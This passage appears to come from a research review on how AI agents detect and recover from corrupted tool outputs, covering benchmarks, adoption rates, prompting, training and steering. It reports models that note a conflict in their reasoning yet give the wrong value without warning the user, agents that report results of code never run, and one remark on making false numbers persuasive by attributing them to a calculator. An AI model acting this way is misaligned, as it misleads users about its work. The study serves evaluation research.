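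The team showed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the camera image, the state of the task and one tool's output, and asked them to accept or reject the output. The test covered 490 planner outputs and 214 detector outputs. Models were scored on F1, which combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of cases it finds, and has a maximum of 100.

On the planner's outputs, GPT-4o scored 43 without help and 60 with step-by-step reasoning and a checklist of common failures. Gemini's score rose from 49 to 65. On the detector's outputs, both models scored between 56 and 69 whatever the prompt, and the disclaimer made almost no difference. They mainly struggled to tell harmful mistakes from harmless ones, and rejected many detector outputs whose only errors concerned objects irrelevant to the task.

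### Noticing, changing plan and recovering

In both of these experiments, the model faced one output at a time. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, has to notice a bad output while doing other work and then respond to it. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured noticing and responding separately in 1,920 runs of six models on 24 tasks. The tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated services for files, share trading, travel booking and similar work.

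Software between the model and the services introduced one fault in each run, except for the runs without faults:

- Timeout: the call returns a timeout error.
- Missing tool: the call returns a message that the tool is unavailable.
- Renamed parameter: the call returns an error about an unknown argument.
- Silent corruption: the call succeeds, but the software alters the result, for example by moving a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

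A run counted as noticing if the model's next message treated the result as a problem. Another language model judged this without knowing whether a fault had occurred, and it agreed with a human on 86% of 92 runs. A run counted as a change of plan if the next action differed from the failed one. This measure has no baseline, because a run without faults has no failed action. A run counted as a recovery if it left the files, bookings and other records in exactly the same state as a separate fault-free run by the same model.

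| Condition | Noticed (%) | Recovered (%) | Called one tool three or more times in a row afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8 | 63.3 | – |
| Timeout | 91.6 | 59.6 | 21.4 |
| Missing tool | 91.2 | 39.9 | 12.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2 | 59.2 | 17.6 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8 | 60.4 | 22.2 |

The models noticed 91.3% of the loud errors and 58.8% of the silent ones. They noticed the three types of loud error almost equally often, even though each type requires a different response, which suggests that the models were reacting to the error message itself.

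The figure for silent errors is probably too generous, since the models also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs where the call had worked. If such false alarms are equally common when there is a fault, the share of silent errors that the models really noticed is

(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 44%

and the same correction gives about 88% for loud errors.

The figures in the recovery column are best compared with 63.3%, which is how often two runs without faults by the same model ended in the same state. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery. The measure covers only the state of the services, so it can make silent corruption seem almost harmless. If a model reads an inflated account balance and reports it to the user, every record is still correct and the run counts as a recovery.

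Models recovered in 55.6% of the runs where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those where they did not, but these figures combine different kinds of fault. Within the same kind of fault, noticing was associated with somewhat better odds of recovery. That association weakened and was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

### Reasoning models and their siblings

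The six models formed three pairs, each from a single model family. In each pair, one model reasons at length before it acts, and the other is instruction-tuned and responds directly. The table gives the results for all four faults together, in percent, with the reasoning model first.

| Family | Noticed | Changed plan | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.0 / 88.2 | 75.2 / 70.8 | 66.5 / 68.3 |
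| DeepSeek (R1 / V3) | 78.6 / 82.5 | 74.6 / 65.9 | 38.9 / 42.1 |
| Qwen3 | 67.5 / 84.0 | 92.6 / 74.8 | 44.2 / 46.6 |

In every family, the reasoning model detected fewer faults and changed its plan more often, but recovery was about the same. The differences were clear only for Qwen3. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the software could not run.

Kraishan suggests that longer reasoning helps a model find another course of action more than it helps the model check a result. The scoring could also explain the pattern, because a model that noticed a fault but did not mention it counts as not having noticed. A reasoning model might deal with a bad result in its private reasoning and change course without mentioning it.

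Kraishan also tried instructing the two Claude models to check after every call whether the result was as expected. The models noticed 60.6% of silent errors without this instruction and 59.6% with it. The disclaimer in the calculator test had worked much better, but the models in that test had only one output to judge. They were also told that the tool could be wrong, whereas the Claude models were only told to check.

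### Recovery when the error is obvious

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built ToolMaze, a benchmark that tests whether agents can work around a failed tool. Each of its 400 tasks uses simulated tools and has five versions, one without faults and four with different faults. A fault is either loud or silent, and either temporary or permanent. If it is temporary, a second call works. If it is permanent, the agent must use a different tool or, if there is none, stop and report the failure. The recovery rate is the share of runs in which the agent encountered the fault and then handled it in a valid way.

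The table shows the average for nine models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their prompt included a warning that tools might fail.

| Fault | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Zhu and colleagues had a language model write the corrupted outputs and instructed it to make the silent errors detectable by common sense alone. Examples include a negative price, a total of 10 for a list of two items, and a record last updated before it was created. The tested models could therefore have rejected most of these outputs, unlike some subtler errors.

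The warning in the prompt helped some models considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71% of the tasks without faults but only 7% of those with a temporary silent error. With the warning, it completed 43% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6% to 28%, and MiniMax-M2.7 did not improve. The warning also told models what to look for, such as missing fields and implausible values, and when to stop.

Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 17.9-point increase in success on tasks without faults, but only a 4.9-point increase in recovery from faults.

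ToolMaze seems to contradict Kraishan's finding that silent errors barely affected recovery, but the two studies define recovery differently. In ToolMaze, the corrupted value usually feeds into later steps, and a model counts as recovering only if it calls the tool again, finds another way or stops. ToolMaze also doesn't separately record whether the model noticed the error. Zhu and colleagues attribute the low recovery rates to excessive trust in tools, but in one of their examples, a model recognised that the data was corrupted and still passed it on to the next tool.

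Software can help models recover from silent errors by pointing the errors out. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested this with four DeepSeek and Qwen models on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent errors. Software checked each result and attached a note naming what was wrong and which tools could help. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), the notes raised success from 10.9% to 28.1%. Most runs still failed, so the notes alone were often not enough.

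### Noticing without repairing

*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what models do after noticing an error. It gave ten recent models the same partly finished tasks, drawn from nine online retail workflows. The last result was correct, silently wrong or an obvious failure, and the model then had to finish the task. Because every model started from the same point, their earlier choices could not affect the comparison.

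The wrong values were more plausible than ToolMaze's. For example, a tool might label a user who mostly watches local football videos as interested in blockchain, because one video mentioned digital tokens for fans. Such a label is hard to reject on sight, but a model can call the tool again and compare the results.

Silent errors cut the models' success to about half of what it was with correct values, and were harder to handle than obvious failures. Zhang and colleagues found that models often did not suspect the wrong value, did not always fetch it again when they did, and did not always use the right value in the rest of the task once they had it. Adding a checking step made models notice errors and refetch values more often, but raised final success only slightly.

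### Whether practice with loud errors helps with silent ones

The largest reported gains in recovery come from training. *PALADIN* describes models fine-tuned on its examples of recovery from failed tool calls. In its results table, the recovery rate of Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, rose from 23.75% to 89.68%. The abstract also gives the second figure as 89.86%, apparently with two digits swapped.

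Training accounts for only part of this gain. When a trained model meets an error, *PALADIN* also looks up the most similar case in a collection of more than 55 known failures and applies the recorded remedy. Without this lookup, Gemma recovered from 61.4% of failures. GPT-5 wrote the example recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the scores partly reflect how closely a model's behaviour matched GPT-5's standard for a good recovery.

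Most of the failures in *PALADIN* produce error messages. The trained models recovered from at least 79% of the errors that were missing from the collection, but those errors also came with messages. The lookup compares error messages, so it would have nothing to match if a tool returned a plausible wrong number.

Kraishan's results suggest that some of what models learn from loud errors could carry over to silent ones. Models already notice about nine in ten loud errors, so practice with them mainly teaches models to retry, correct the call, switch tools or stop. Those responses are equally useful after a silent error, and the losses in RITE show that models need them. But practice with loud errors gives a model no reason to check a result that seems normal, which is the first step where models fail with silent errors.

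In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on customer-service tasks with six kinds of loud error and three silent ones: partial data, outdated values and false facts. Before this training, the model succeeded on new tasks 64.3% of the time without faults and 20.1% with them. Training raised the success rate with faults to 26.4%. Adding guidance to the prompt on substitute tools and the odds that a retry would work raised it to 36.9% without training, and combining the two raised it to 40.8%.

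The guidance helped most with several of the loud errors, while the extra gain from training was larger for false facts and for errors involving access rights or changed formats. Training can therefore improve how a model handles at least one kind of silent error, false facts. But the model was trained on both false facts and error messages, so the experiment does not show whether training on loud errors alone would have been enough. Researchers could test this directly by training a model only on failures that come with an error message and then giving it plausible wrong values.

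## Fourteen models given corrupted search results and code output

A model can detect a wrong output and still repeat it, so the most direct test of overreliance is whether the wrong value appears in the final answer. In September 2026, researchers gave 14 models corrupted web search results and corrupted Python output. When the errors were plausible, the models repeated the wrong value in 68.0% of the search runs and 35.5% of the code runs, often on questions they answered correctly without a tool. Some of this reliance was reasonable, because a working Python interpreter is almost always right. Instructions to compare or check outputs lowered the rates by 5 to 10 percentage points, and further training barely helped.

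### How the team corrupted the outputs

For the code test, the team generated 300 calculations, 50 each of addition, multiplication, division, remainders, powers and logarithms, mostly using numbers of up to 1,000 with three decimal places. The model writes a Python program and Python runs it, but software multiplies every number in the output by a fixed factor before the model sees it. For a simpler calculation, 48 × 37, Python returns 1776, but with an error of 25% (a factor of 1.25), the model sees 2220.

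The software drew the size of each error at random, between 1% and 100% for plausible errors and between 101% and 10,000% for large ones. Small errors were more common, with about as many below 10% as between 10% and 100%. In half of the problems, the software divided by the factor (1.25 for a 25% error) instead of multiplying. It also flipped the sign in half of the problems. A 25% error can turn 1776 into 2220, 1420.8, −2220 or −1420.8.

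The factor stays the same throughout a problem, so rerunning the code still returns 2220. Other checks would expose the fault. A program that prints 1 would show 1.25, and one that tests whether 48 * 37 equals 2220 would print "False", because that output contains no number to change.

For the search test, the team used 418 questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions whose answers its makers keep up to date. The models wrote their own queries, and a real search engine answered them. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then rewrote the results so that every relevant passage gave the same wrong answer. The wrong answers were of three kinds:

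- Plausible: an answer that used to be right, or one that is easy to confuse with the right one.
- Transplanted: the right answer to a different question.
- Invented: a name that does not exist or an absurd number, such as 54543 for the year 1971.

Searching again could not reveal the truth, because the software corrupted every later result in the same way.

### Adoption and override

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the model's final answer repeats the wrong value. For search, the team counted only runs in which the wrong value reached the model. The override rate is the same share, but only for questions the model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

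Suppose a tool gives a model wrong results for 100 questions, and the model repeats them in 60 of its answers. Without the tool, the model answers 50 of the 100 questions correctly, but with it, the model repeats the wrong result on 20 of those 50. Its adoption rate is 60%, and its override rate is 20 / 50 = 40%. The override rate is the better measure of overreliance, because a model that does not know the answer has little reason to reject a wrong one from the tool.

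The table gives the averages for the 14 models when the errors were plausible. In the third row, the tool is a sub-agent, a second language model that reads a document and reports back.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Python | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Sub-agent | about 40% | 26.8% |

The models accepted wrong code output almost as often on calculations they could do alone as on the rest.

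### Which wrong numbers the models accepted

The models differed most in how they handled corrupted code output. GPT-5.4-nano repeated the wrong output in 60.4% of its runs, while Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, did so in 4.9%. Muse Glimmer was not generally better than the others at rejecting wrong results, since it adopted 67.7% of the plausible wrong search results.

How often the models adopted a wrong result also depended on the operation. On average, they adopted 13.0% of the wrong sums, 15.8% of the remainders, 36.6% of the quotients, 42.7% of the products, 48.0% of the powers and 57.1% of the logarithms. The override rates follow almost the same order, so models deferred more to Python on harder operations even when they had got the answer right without it.

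A wrong sign was the clearest clue that an output was wrong. The models adopted 56.3% of the wrong outputs that had the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. Still, GPT-5.4-nano repeated 43.8% of the outputs with the wrong sign. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, repeated the wrong output for every logarithm, even though the correct answers were all positive and about half of the wrong outputs were negative.

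The size of an error mattered less than its sign. When the output was at least twice the true value or less than half of it, the average override rate fell from 33.5% to 22.7%. In the search test, the rate fell from 56.4% for plausible answers to 26.8% for invented ones and 6.6% for transplanted ones. The models may have rejected transplanted answers more often because many are the wrong kind of thing, such as a person's name in reply to a question about a date, whereas an invented name fits the question.

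Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering adopted plausible but wrong code output less often than the versions that answer directly. The difference was 12.8 points for the 30-billion-parameter model and 18.7 points for the 235-billion-parameter model. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts, but that study scored what the models wrote about a result, while this one scored their answers.

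The team also tested seven of the models on GSM-Hard, the grade-school problems with one very large number. They kept 871 of the 1,319 questions after dropping faulty ones and those that the large numbers had left unchanged. Without Python, the models solved 72.3% on average. When they called Python and got corrupted output, they adopted the wrong value in 21.5% of runs. The two Gemma models did so in about 2%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 36.4%.

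This test had no flipped signs, so the fair comparison is with the calculations whose sign stayed the same, where the same seven models averaged 66%. Word problems may make a faulty output easier to recognise because their answers are often whole numbers of people or objects, and multiplying 75 cars by 1.25 gives 93.75. Their arithmetic is also simpler than logarithms and powers of decimal numbers.

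### Larger models and harder tasks

Most of the 14 models are small or inexpensive, so the team gave 90 of the search questions to four larger models, once with plausible but wrong search results and once without search.

| Model | Correct without search | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
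| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

The four models' override rates are well below the other 14 models' average of 56.4%, but the samples are too small to rank the four. Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, has a 95% interval of 13.6% to 54.5%. Because there was only one attempt without search, a lucky guess counts as knowing the answer. The team used GPT-5.6 models to write the corrupted text but did not test them as agents, so these results do not show whether newer models are more cautious.

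The problem persisted on longer tasks. In one, the model had to find a literary fact, look up a number for it in a table and do a calculation with that number. Six models solved 98.4% of these problems when search and Python both worked, and 19.8% when both returned corrupted results.

How often the models repeated a sub-agent's false claim depended on how familiar the document was. The models had to summarise 15 well-known papers, 15 nineteenth-century novels and 15 papers first released after May 1, 2026. They repeated the false claim in 24.0% of the summaries of well-known papers, 40.8% of those of novels and 55.4% of those of new papers.

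### The same wrong number from a program and from a user

The team also tested whether the source of a wrong value matters by giving six models the same wrong information as a tool output, a user message, or background text under the heading "Context". The table shows adoption rates.

| Source of the wrong value | Code | Search | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | 40.2% | 75.4% | 39.0% |
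| User | 1.8% | 77.4% | 36.7% |
| Background text | 3.8% | 82.7% | 37.4% |

The models almost never adopted a wrong calculation result when it came from the user, but they did in 40.2% of runs when Python appeared to have computed it. They could do most of this arithmetic themselves, and evidently did when the number came from the user. For search results and summaries, the source made little difference, probably because the models had no comparable way to work out the answer.

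The source alone does not explain the 38-point gap for code. In the tool runs, the prompt told the model to solve the problem with Python, and the model wrote the program itself. In the other runs, the model had no tool, and the number was given in its prompt. A model might defer to Python partly because the prompt told it to use Python.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) kept the wrong value fixed and changed how the prompt described its origin. All nine models tested on arithmetic adopted the wrong value more often when the prompt attributed it to a tool than when it attributed it to the user. They also gave less weight to their own initial answer when the value was attributed to a tool. When the value came from the user, all nine followed "my calculator showed" more than "I believe the answer is".

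In that study, describing a number as a machine's output influenced the models, whether or not a machine had produced it. Anyone who can write text into a model's context could therefore make a false number more persuasive by calling it a calculator's result.

### Models that noticed the conflict and gave the wrong value anyway

A model may notice that a value is corrupted and still adopt it. Nearly every model called Python more often when Python's output was corrupted, which suggests that many were checking it. The team had GPT-5.6-Luna read the last piece of reasoning before each wrong final answer. Two Qwen3 models were the most informative because their maker provides their full reasoning, not just a summary.

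| Code runs that ended in the wrong value | Qwen3, 30 billion | Qwen3, 235 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 355 | 173 |
| Reasoning mentioned a conflict | 87.9% | 96.0% |
| Reasoning contained the correct value | 73.0% | 64.2% |
| Final answer warned the user | 0% | 6.9% |

In the 48 × 37 example, such a model would work out 1776, note that Python returned 2220, and then answer 2220 without mentioning the disagreement. The model fails to act on a doubt it has already written down. This may come from the prompt, which told the model to use the tool, or from training in which Python was nearly always right. The study did not separate these explanations.

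The conflict figures are probably somewhat too high, because the label also covers remarks about rounding, formatting and failed programs, which need not mean that the model doubted the value. In a check on 394 reasoning records from the search test, the judge agreed with human readers on 87.8%, and the humans did not see about one in six of the conflicts it reported. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) also gives reason for caution about such labels. Two language models that sorted agents' behaviour into types agreed only moderately, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.91 for comparing final answers with the known truth, which is the kind of comparison used for the adoption rates.

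The models rarely warned the user about a conflict. Across the search and code tests, 4.2% of answers containing a wrong value came with a warning. Muse Glimmer gave a warning in 53.3% of the search runs where its answer contained a wrong value, and without that model the overall figure drops to 1.5%. A warning would have been useful even when the model could not determine which value was right, because the user could then have checked.

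### When it is reasonable to defer to a tool

In these tests, the corrupted output was always wrong, so rejecting it was the right choice. In ordinary use, a model has no advance information about whether a tool's output is wrong, and can only weigh how reliable the tool is against how reliable its own answer is.

Suppose a model is right on a proportion m of a certain kind of question without help, and the tool is right on a proportion t. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and that two wrong answers never happen to match. The two then agree only when both are right, so they disagree in a proportion 1 − mt of cases. The tool is right and the model wrong in a proportion t(1 − m). Among the disagreements, the tool is therefore right in

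t(1 − m) / (1 − mt)

With m = 0.85 and t = 0.99, this is 0.1485 / 0.1585, or about 94%. The table shows the same calculation for less reliable tools.

| Tool is right | In a disagreement: tool right | Model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 93.7% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| 85% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 13.0% | 73.9% | 13.0% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 83.6% | 14.8% |

When sources disagree, a model should use the one that is more reliable for the question. If an interpreter is right 99% of the time and a model is right 85% of the time, the model should accept the interpreter's output in most disagreements, so a high adoption rate for code does not by itself prove bad judgement. The same figures show why the opposite behaviour, Tool Ignored, is a failure. Xu and colleagues found it in models that kept their own wrong answer when a working interpreter had returned the right one.

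The same reasoning explains the tests in which a sub-agent read a long text and answered questions about it for a main model that had not read it. Seven models adopted 94.7% of the false reports. Without a report, they got only 40.3% of the four-choice questions right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so trusting the reports was sensible even though they were false.

A model has more reason to trust a search result about a fact that changes, since its own knowledge may be out of date. The 14 models adopted wrong results more often for fast-changing facts (76.6%) than for facts that never change (59.7%). On questions they could answer correctly on their own, however, the rates were almost equal, at 56.1% for fast-changing facts and 53.9% for permanent ones.

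An implausible output changes the verdict because a working tool hardly ever produces one. Suppose again that the tool is right 99% of the time, which gives odds of 99 to 1 in its favour. Suppose that a rough check rejects a correct output one time in a thousand, through a slip in the check, and rejects half of all wrong outputs. If the check rejects this output, the odds become

99 × 0.001 / 0.5 ≈ 0.2

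or about 17% that the tool is right. A single failed check can outweigh a long record of reliability.

A rough estimate rules out 2220 as the output for 48 × 37, because the product must be less than 50 × 40 = 2000. An output of −2220 is even easier to reject, since two positive numbers cannot have a negative product. The cases where models adopted an output with the wrong sign are therefore hard to excuse. An output of 1794, which is 1% too high, is harder to reject. A model would have to rely on its own multiplication over Python's, or work out that the last digit should be 6 because 8 × 7 = 56.

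Some wrong outputs pass every check of this kind. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) describes an agent that asks a tool which store had the highest revenue. The tool reports the correct amount, $450,000, but names the wrong store. The amount is positive and of a normal size, and only the original rows of the table show which store it belongs to.

### Prompts that asked for a comparison or a check

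The team tried three extra instructions on six of the models:

- Compare: set the output against what the model already knows, or can work out, before answering.
- Verify: if the output conflicts with such knowledge, make one further check of a different kind instead of repeating the same call.
- Disclose: if the evidence conflicts, give the user the competing claims and the reason for choosing one.

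The table shows accuracy when the tool worked, followed by adoption when its output contained a plausible error.

| Instruction | Search | Code | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% / 75.4% | 99.8% / 40.2% | 68.1% / 39.0% |
| Compare | 90.9% / 67.6% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 63.7% / 29.3% |
| Verify | 94.2% / 70.0% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 69.9% / 35.2% |
| Disclose | 93.3% / 72.0% | 99.9% / 38.6% | 66.4% / 38.0% |

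Verify has the best balance, since it lowered adoption for all three tools without reducing accuracy when the tools worked. Kraishan's instruction to check every result had no effect on noticing. The Verify instruction is more specific, telling the model when to check and what kind of check to make.

The effects of the instructions varied widely between models. On code, Verify cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3%, and Compare cut GPT-5.4-mini's from 48.8% to 23.7%. Neither instruction lowered the rate much for Gemma-4-31B or Muse Glimmer. Most of the average drop in search accuracy under Compare came from one model, the smaller Qwen3, whose accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. It seems to have searched less under Compare, since it received wrong results on only 204 of the 418 questions, compared with 381 under Verify.

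Part of the gain on search also comes from a change in which questions could be counted. GPT-5.4-mini's adoption rate fell from 72.0% to 56.1% under the Compare instruction, but only from 70.2% to 67.1% on the 316 questions where it received the wrong result both with and without the instruction. The instruction led the model to search on additional questions, and on most of those it did not adopt the wrong result.

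### Whether a second look can find the truth

The experiment limited how much checking could help, because every search returned the same wrong answer and every Python output was wrong by the same factor. Tao and Yin tested how much this matters with agents that analysed small tables. Software corrupted what a tool returned but left the tables intact. The corruption lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on 118 tasks by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software that ran the agent.

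They then compared four ways of working, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same tasks. In this comparison, the software corrupted only one output, so later calls could return correct data.

| Method | Tasks solved with a corrupted output |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| Two separate attempts, second answer kept | 100% |
| Second attempt checks the first answer against the data | 90% |
| The same, with a checklist of common errors in both attempts | 97% |

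Starting again did at least as well as asking for a check. The second attempt did not see the first answer, so that answer could not influence it. But an error that occurs only on the first attempt is the easiest kind for a retry to fix.

Tao and Yin tested the effect of the instruction separately from that of the evidence, using 24 questions about public tables. All the models' first answers were wrong because the software had corrupted every relevant value. When the software returned correct data the second time, all 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews succeeded, but none did when it returned corrupted data again. In other runs, the software could corrupt any output, including those of the checks. In 78 of the 101 cases in which an agent checked and still gave the wrong answer, every check was corrupted. The extra attempts raised the average time from 17 seconds to between 34 and 40.

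Other experiments support this. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, researchers replaced one important search result in tasks that agents had previously solved, but left all later results unaltered. Agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged, though mostly without mentioning the error. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) instead made the misleading output persist. Agents that had benefited from working tools could then do worse than they did with no tool evidence. Prompts that urged scepticism helped only modestly, and asking again often led the agent back to the answer it would have given without the tool.

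A separate model can also do the checking. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports that 6 to 26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident but invented answer, usually because the agent accepted the faulty data when it first saw it. Such answers became less common when a second model checked the agent's claims against the recorded tool outputs and sent back corrections. The second model can catch an agent that misstates what a tool returned, but it needs another source to catch a recorded output that is plausible but false.

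### Reliability labels

A tool's provider may know how reliable its results are. In the 14-model study, six models were told to consider reliability labels attached to the corrupted search results. They adopted 75.4% of the wrong answers without a label, 74.9% with a high-reliability label, and 70.3% with a low-reliability label. On matched questions, the low-reliability label reduced adoption by 4.0 points.

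Stated reliability scores had a similarly weak effect. Adoption was 71.5% for a score of 0.10 and 73.7% for 0.95. By the calculation above, a tool that is right 10% of the time should be right in under 2% of its disagreements with a model that is right 85% of the time. The models evidently did not use the score this way, although a doubtful result may have been the only candidate on questions they could not answer. When labels named Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X as the source, adoption was between 71.1% and 72.4%. None of the labels had a clear effect when the prompt did not mention them.

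### Training models to resist, and steering them

The team also tried to train three models to resist wrong search results, using four methods:

- Fine-tuning on 194 successful solutions with correct search results.
- Fine-tuning on the same solutions plus 64 in which a model had resisted a wrong result.
- Preference training on 327 pairs of responses to the same wrong result, which makes the response that resists more likely than the one that adopts.
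- Reinforcement learning on 452 questions, each with both a correct and a corrupted search result, and a reward for the right answer.

The table shows the change in percentage points after training, first in accuracy when results are correct and then in how often models adopt wrong ones. A successful method would leave the first number near zero and make the second strongly negative.

| Method | Qwen3, 30 billion | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
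|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, correct results only | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| Fine-tuning, with resistance | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
| Preference training | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only preference training lowered adoption in all three models, and for two of them the reduction was small enough that it could have been chance. Training on examples of resistance did not reliably make models more resistant. However, there were only 64 examples, all written by Qwen3, so the other two models were imitating reasoning unlike their own. Larger training sets might work better.

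It was important that the reinforcement learning mixed correct and corrupted results. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) trained models only on misleading guidance about how to solve a task, and kept reliable guidance for the test. The paper notes that a model can satisfy such training either by rejecting bad guidance or by ignoring all guidance. With tools, ignoring everything would produce Tool Ignored. Including correct results guards against this. In the 14-model study it kept accuracy almost unchanged, but it did not by itself make the models better at telling correct results from corrupted ones.

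The models may already have the information they need to detect a wrong tool output. The team recorded three models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, just after the first Python output. They compared runs in which a model accepted a correct output with runs in which it accepted a wrong one. Given a random run of each kind, a simple classifier rated the wrong one as more likely to be wrong at least 99.3% of the time. The classifier may have partly detected a side effect of the corruption, since multiplying a result by an arbitrary factor can add decimal places.

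The team tried to use such a difference through activation steering. They calculated the average change in activations between correct and corrupted outputs, and added a multiple of it to the model's activations while it wrote the rest of its answer. The table shows the results at three steering strengths for the smaller Qwen3 on 100 new calculations.

| Strength | Adoption of wrong output | Correct despite wrong output | Correct with a working tool |
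|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 23% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |

Mild steering helped this model a little. Strong steering nearly stopped it from adopting wrong outputs, but also left it unable to do the task even when Python worked. For Gemma-4-31B, mild steering lowered adoption from 28% to 25% but also cut correct answers from 17% to 7%, so the model was rejecting some wrong outputs without finding the correct answers.

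## Correct answers with weak reasoning, and reports of code that was never run

A correct final answer does not show that the model's reasoning is sound or that it did the work it describes. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) had seven models solve competition problems with and without a Python interpreter. With Python, the models got more answers right on average, but they more often checked cases instead of giving the argument the problem called for. Models can also report the results of code that never ran. In tests with missing or broken tools, newer models did this much less often than older ones, but still did it sometimes.

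### Problems that code can help with but not finish

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues at Megagon Labs published the study at the language-processing conference ACL 2026. They had GPT-5 judge whether Python would help with each of about 3,500 competition problems, and whether Python alone would be enough. They kept the 1,679 problems where Python would help but reasoning would still be needed, and called the set PyMath. Two of the researchers labelled 40 random problems themselves, and both agreed with 76.2% of GPT-5's choices, so perhaps a quarter of the set does not quite fit these criteria.

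The test used 1,000 of these problems. Each model had its maker's own code interpreter and decided whether to use it. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%.

The team then judged the reasoning behind correct answers in three ways:

- Preference: GPT-5 read a model's solutions with and without Python, in random order. It scored each for errors of logic, unproven assumptions, poor strategy and miscalculation, and preferred the one with the lower average.
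- Missing steps: GPT-5 divided a reference solution into steps and counted how many the model's solution left out.
- Step scores: a separate model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 800,000 labelled steps, rated whether each step was correct.

The table shows percentages.

| Model | Correct without Python | Correct with Python | Comparisons in which the judge preferred the solution without Python |
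|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 54.4 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 54.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 |
| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 52.4 |

The paper's abstract reports an accuracy gain of up to 19.3 points with Python and a preference of up to 41.5% for solutions without tools, but the two figures come from different models. The 19.3-point gain is o4-mini's, and the judge slightly preferred that model's solutions with Python. The 41.5% is for GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell when it had Python. It is a relative difference, since 58.6 is 41.5% more than 41.4. The two models that gained most from Python, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, are also the two whose Python solutions the judge preferred.

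The other measures point more consistently to weaker reasoning, though the effects are small. All seven models left out more of the reference steps when they had Python (48.8% on average, against 46.2% without it), and the step scores fell for six of the seven.

### What the models got wrong

GPT-5 also labelled the types of error in each solution. With Python, miscalculations became rarer, while errors of logic, unproven assumptions and poor strategies became more common in nearly all the models. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this pattern tool-induced myopia, in which the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. They do not count code as a sign of myopia if it only carries out a calculation, such as finding a determinant, and the solution also contains the necessary derivation.

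The gap generally widened as the number of tool calls rose. The length and complexity of the code did not explain the missing steps, but problem difficulty might. Harder problems probably lead a model to run more code and make a complete argument harder to write, and the comparison does not separate the effect of tool calls from that of difficulty.

The weaker models often used phrases such as "systematic checks show" before replacing an argument with a check. GPT-5 tended to use results from code in place of a derivation without any such phrase, which makes the gap harder to spot.

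### Checking cases and proving

One problem in the paper asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash first used algebra, but only for the case where the two largest numbers form the third pair. This gave the set from 6 to 11, since 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. It then wrote a program that tried all 15 ways of pairing the numbers for each starting number up to some bound. The program found two more sets, 1 to 6 and 2 to 7:

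1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 5

2 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 7

The model concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions" and gave all three sets, which is the correct answer.

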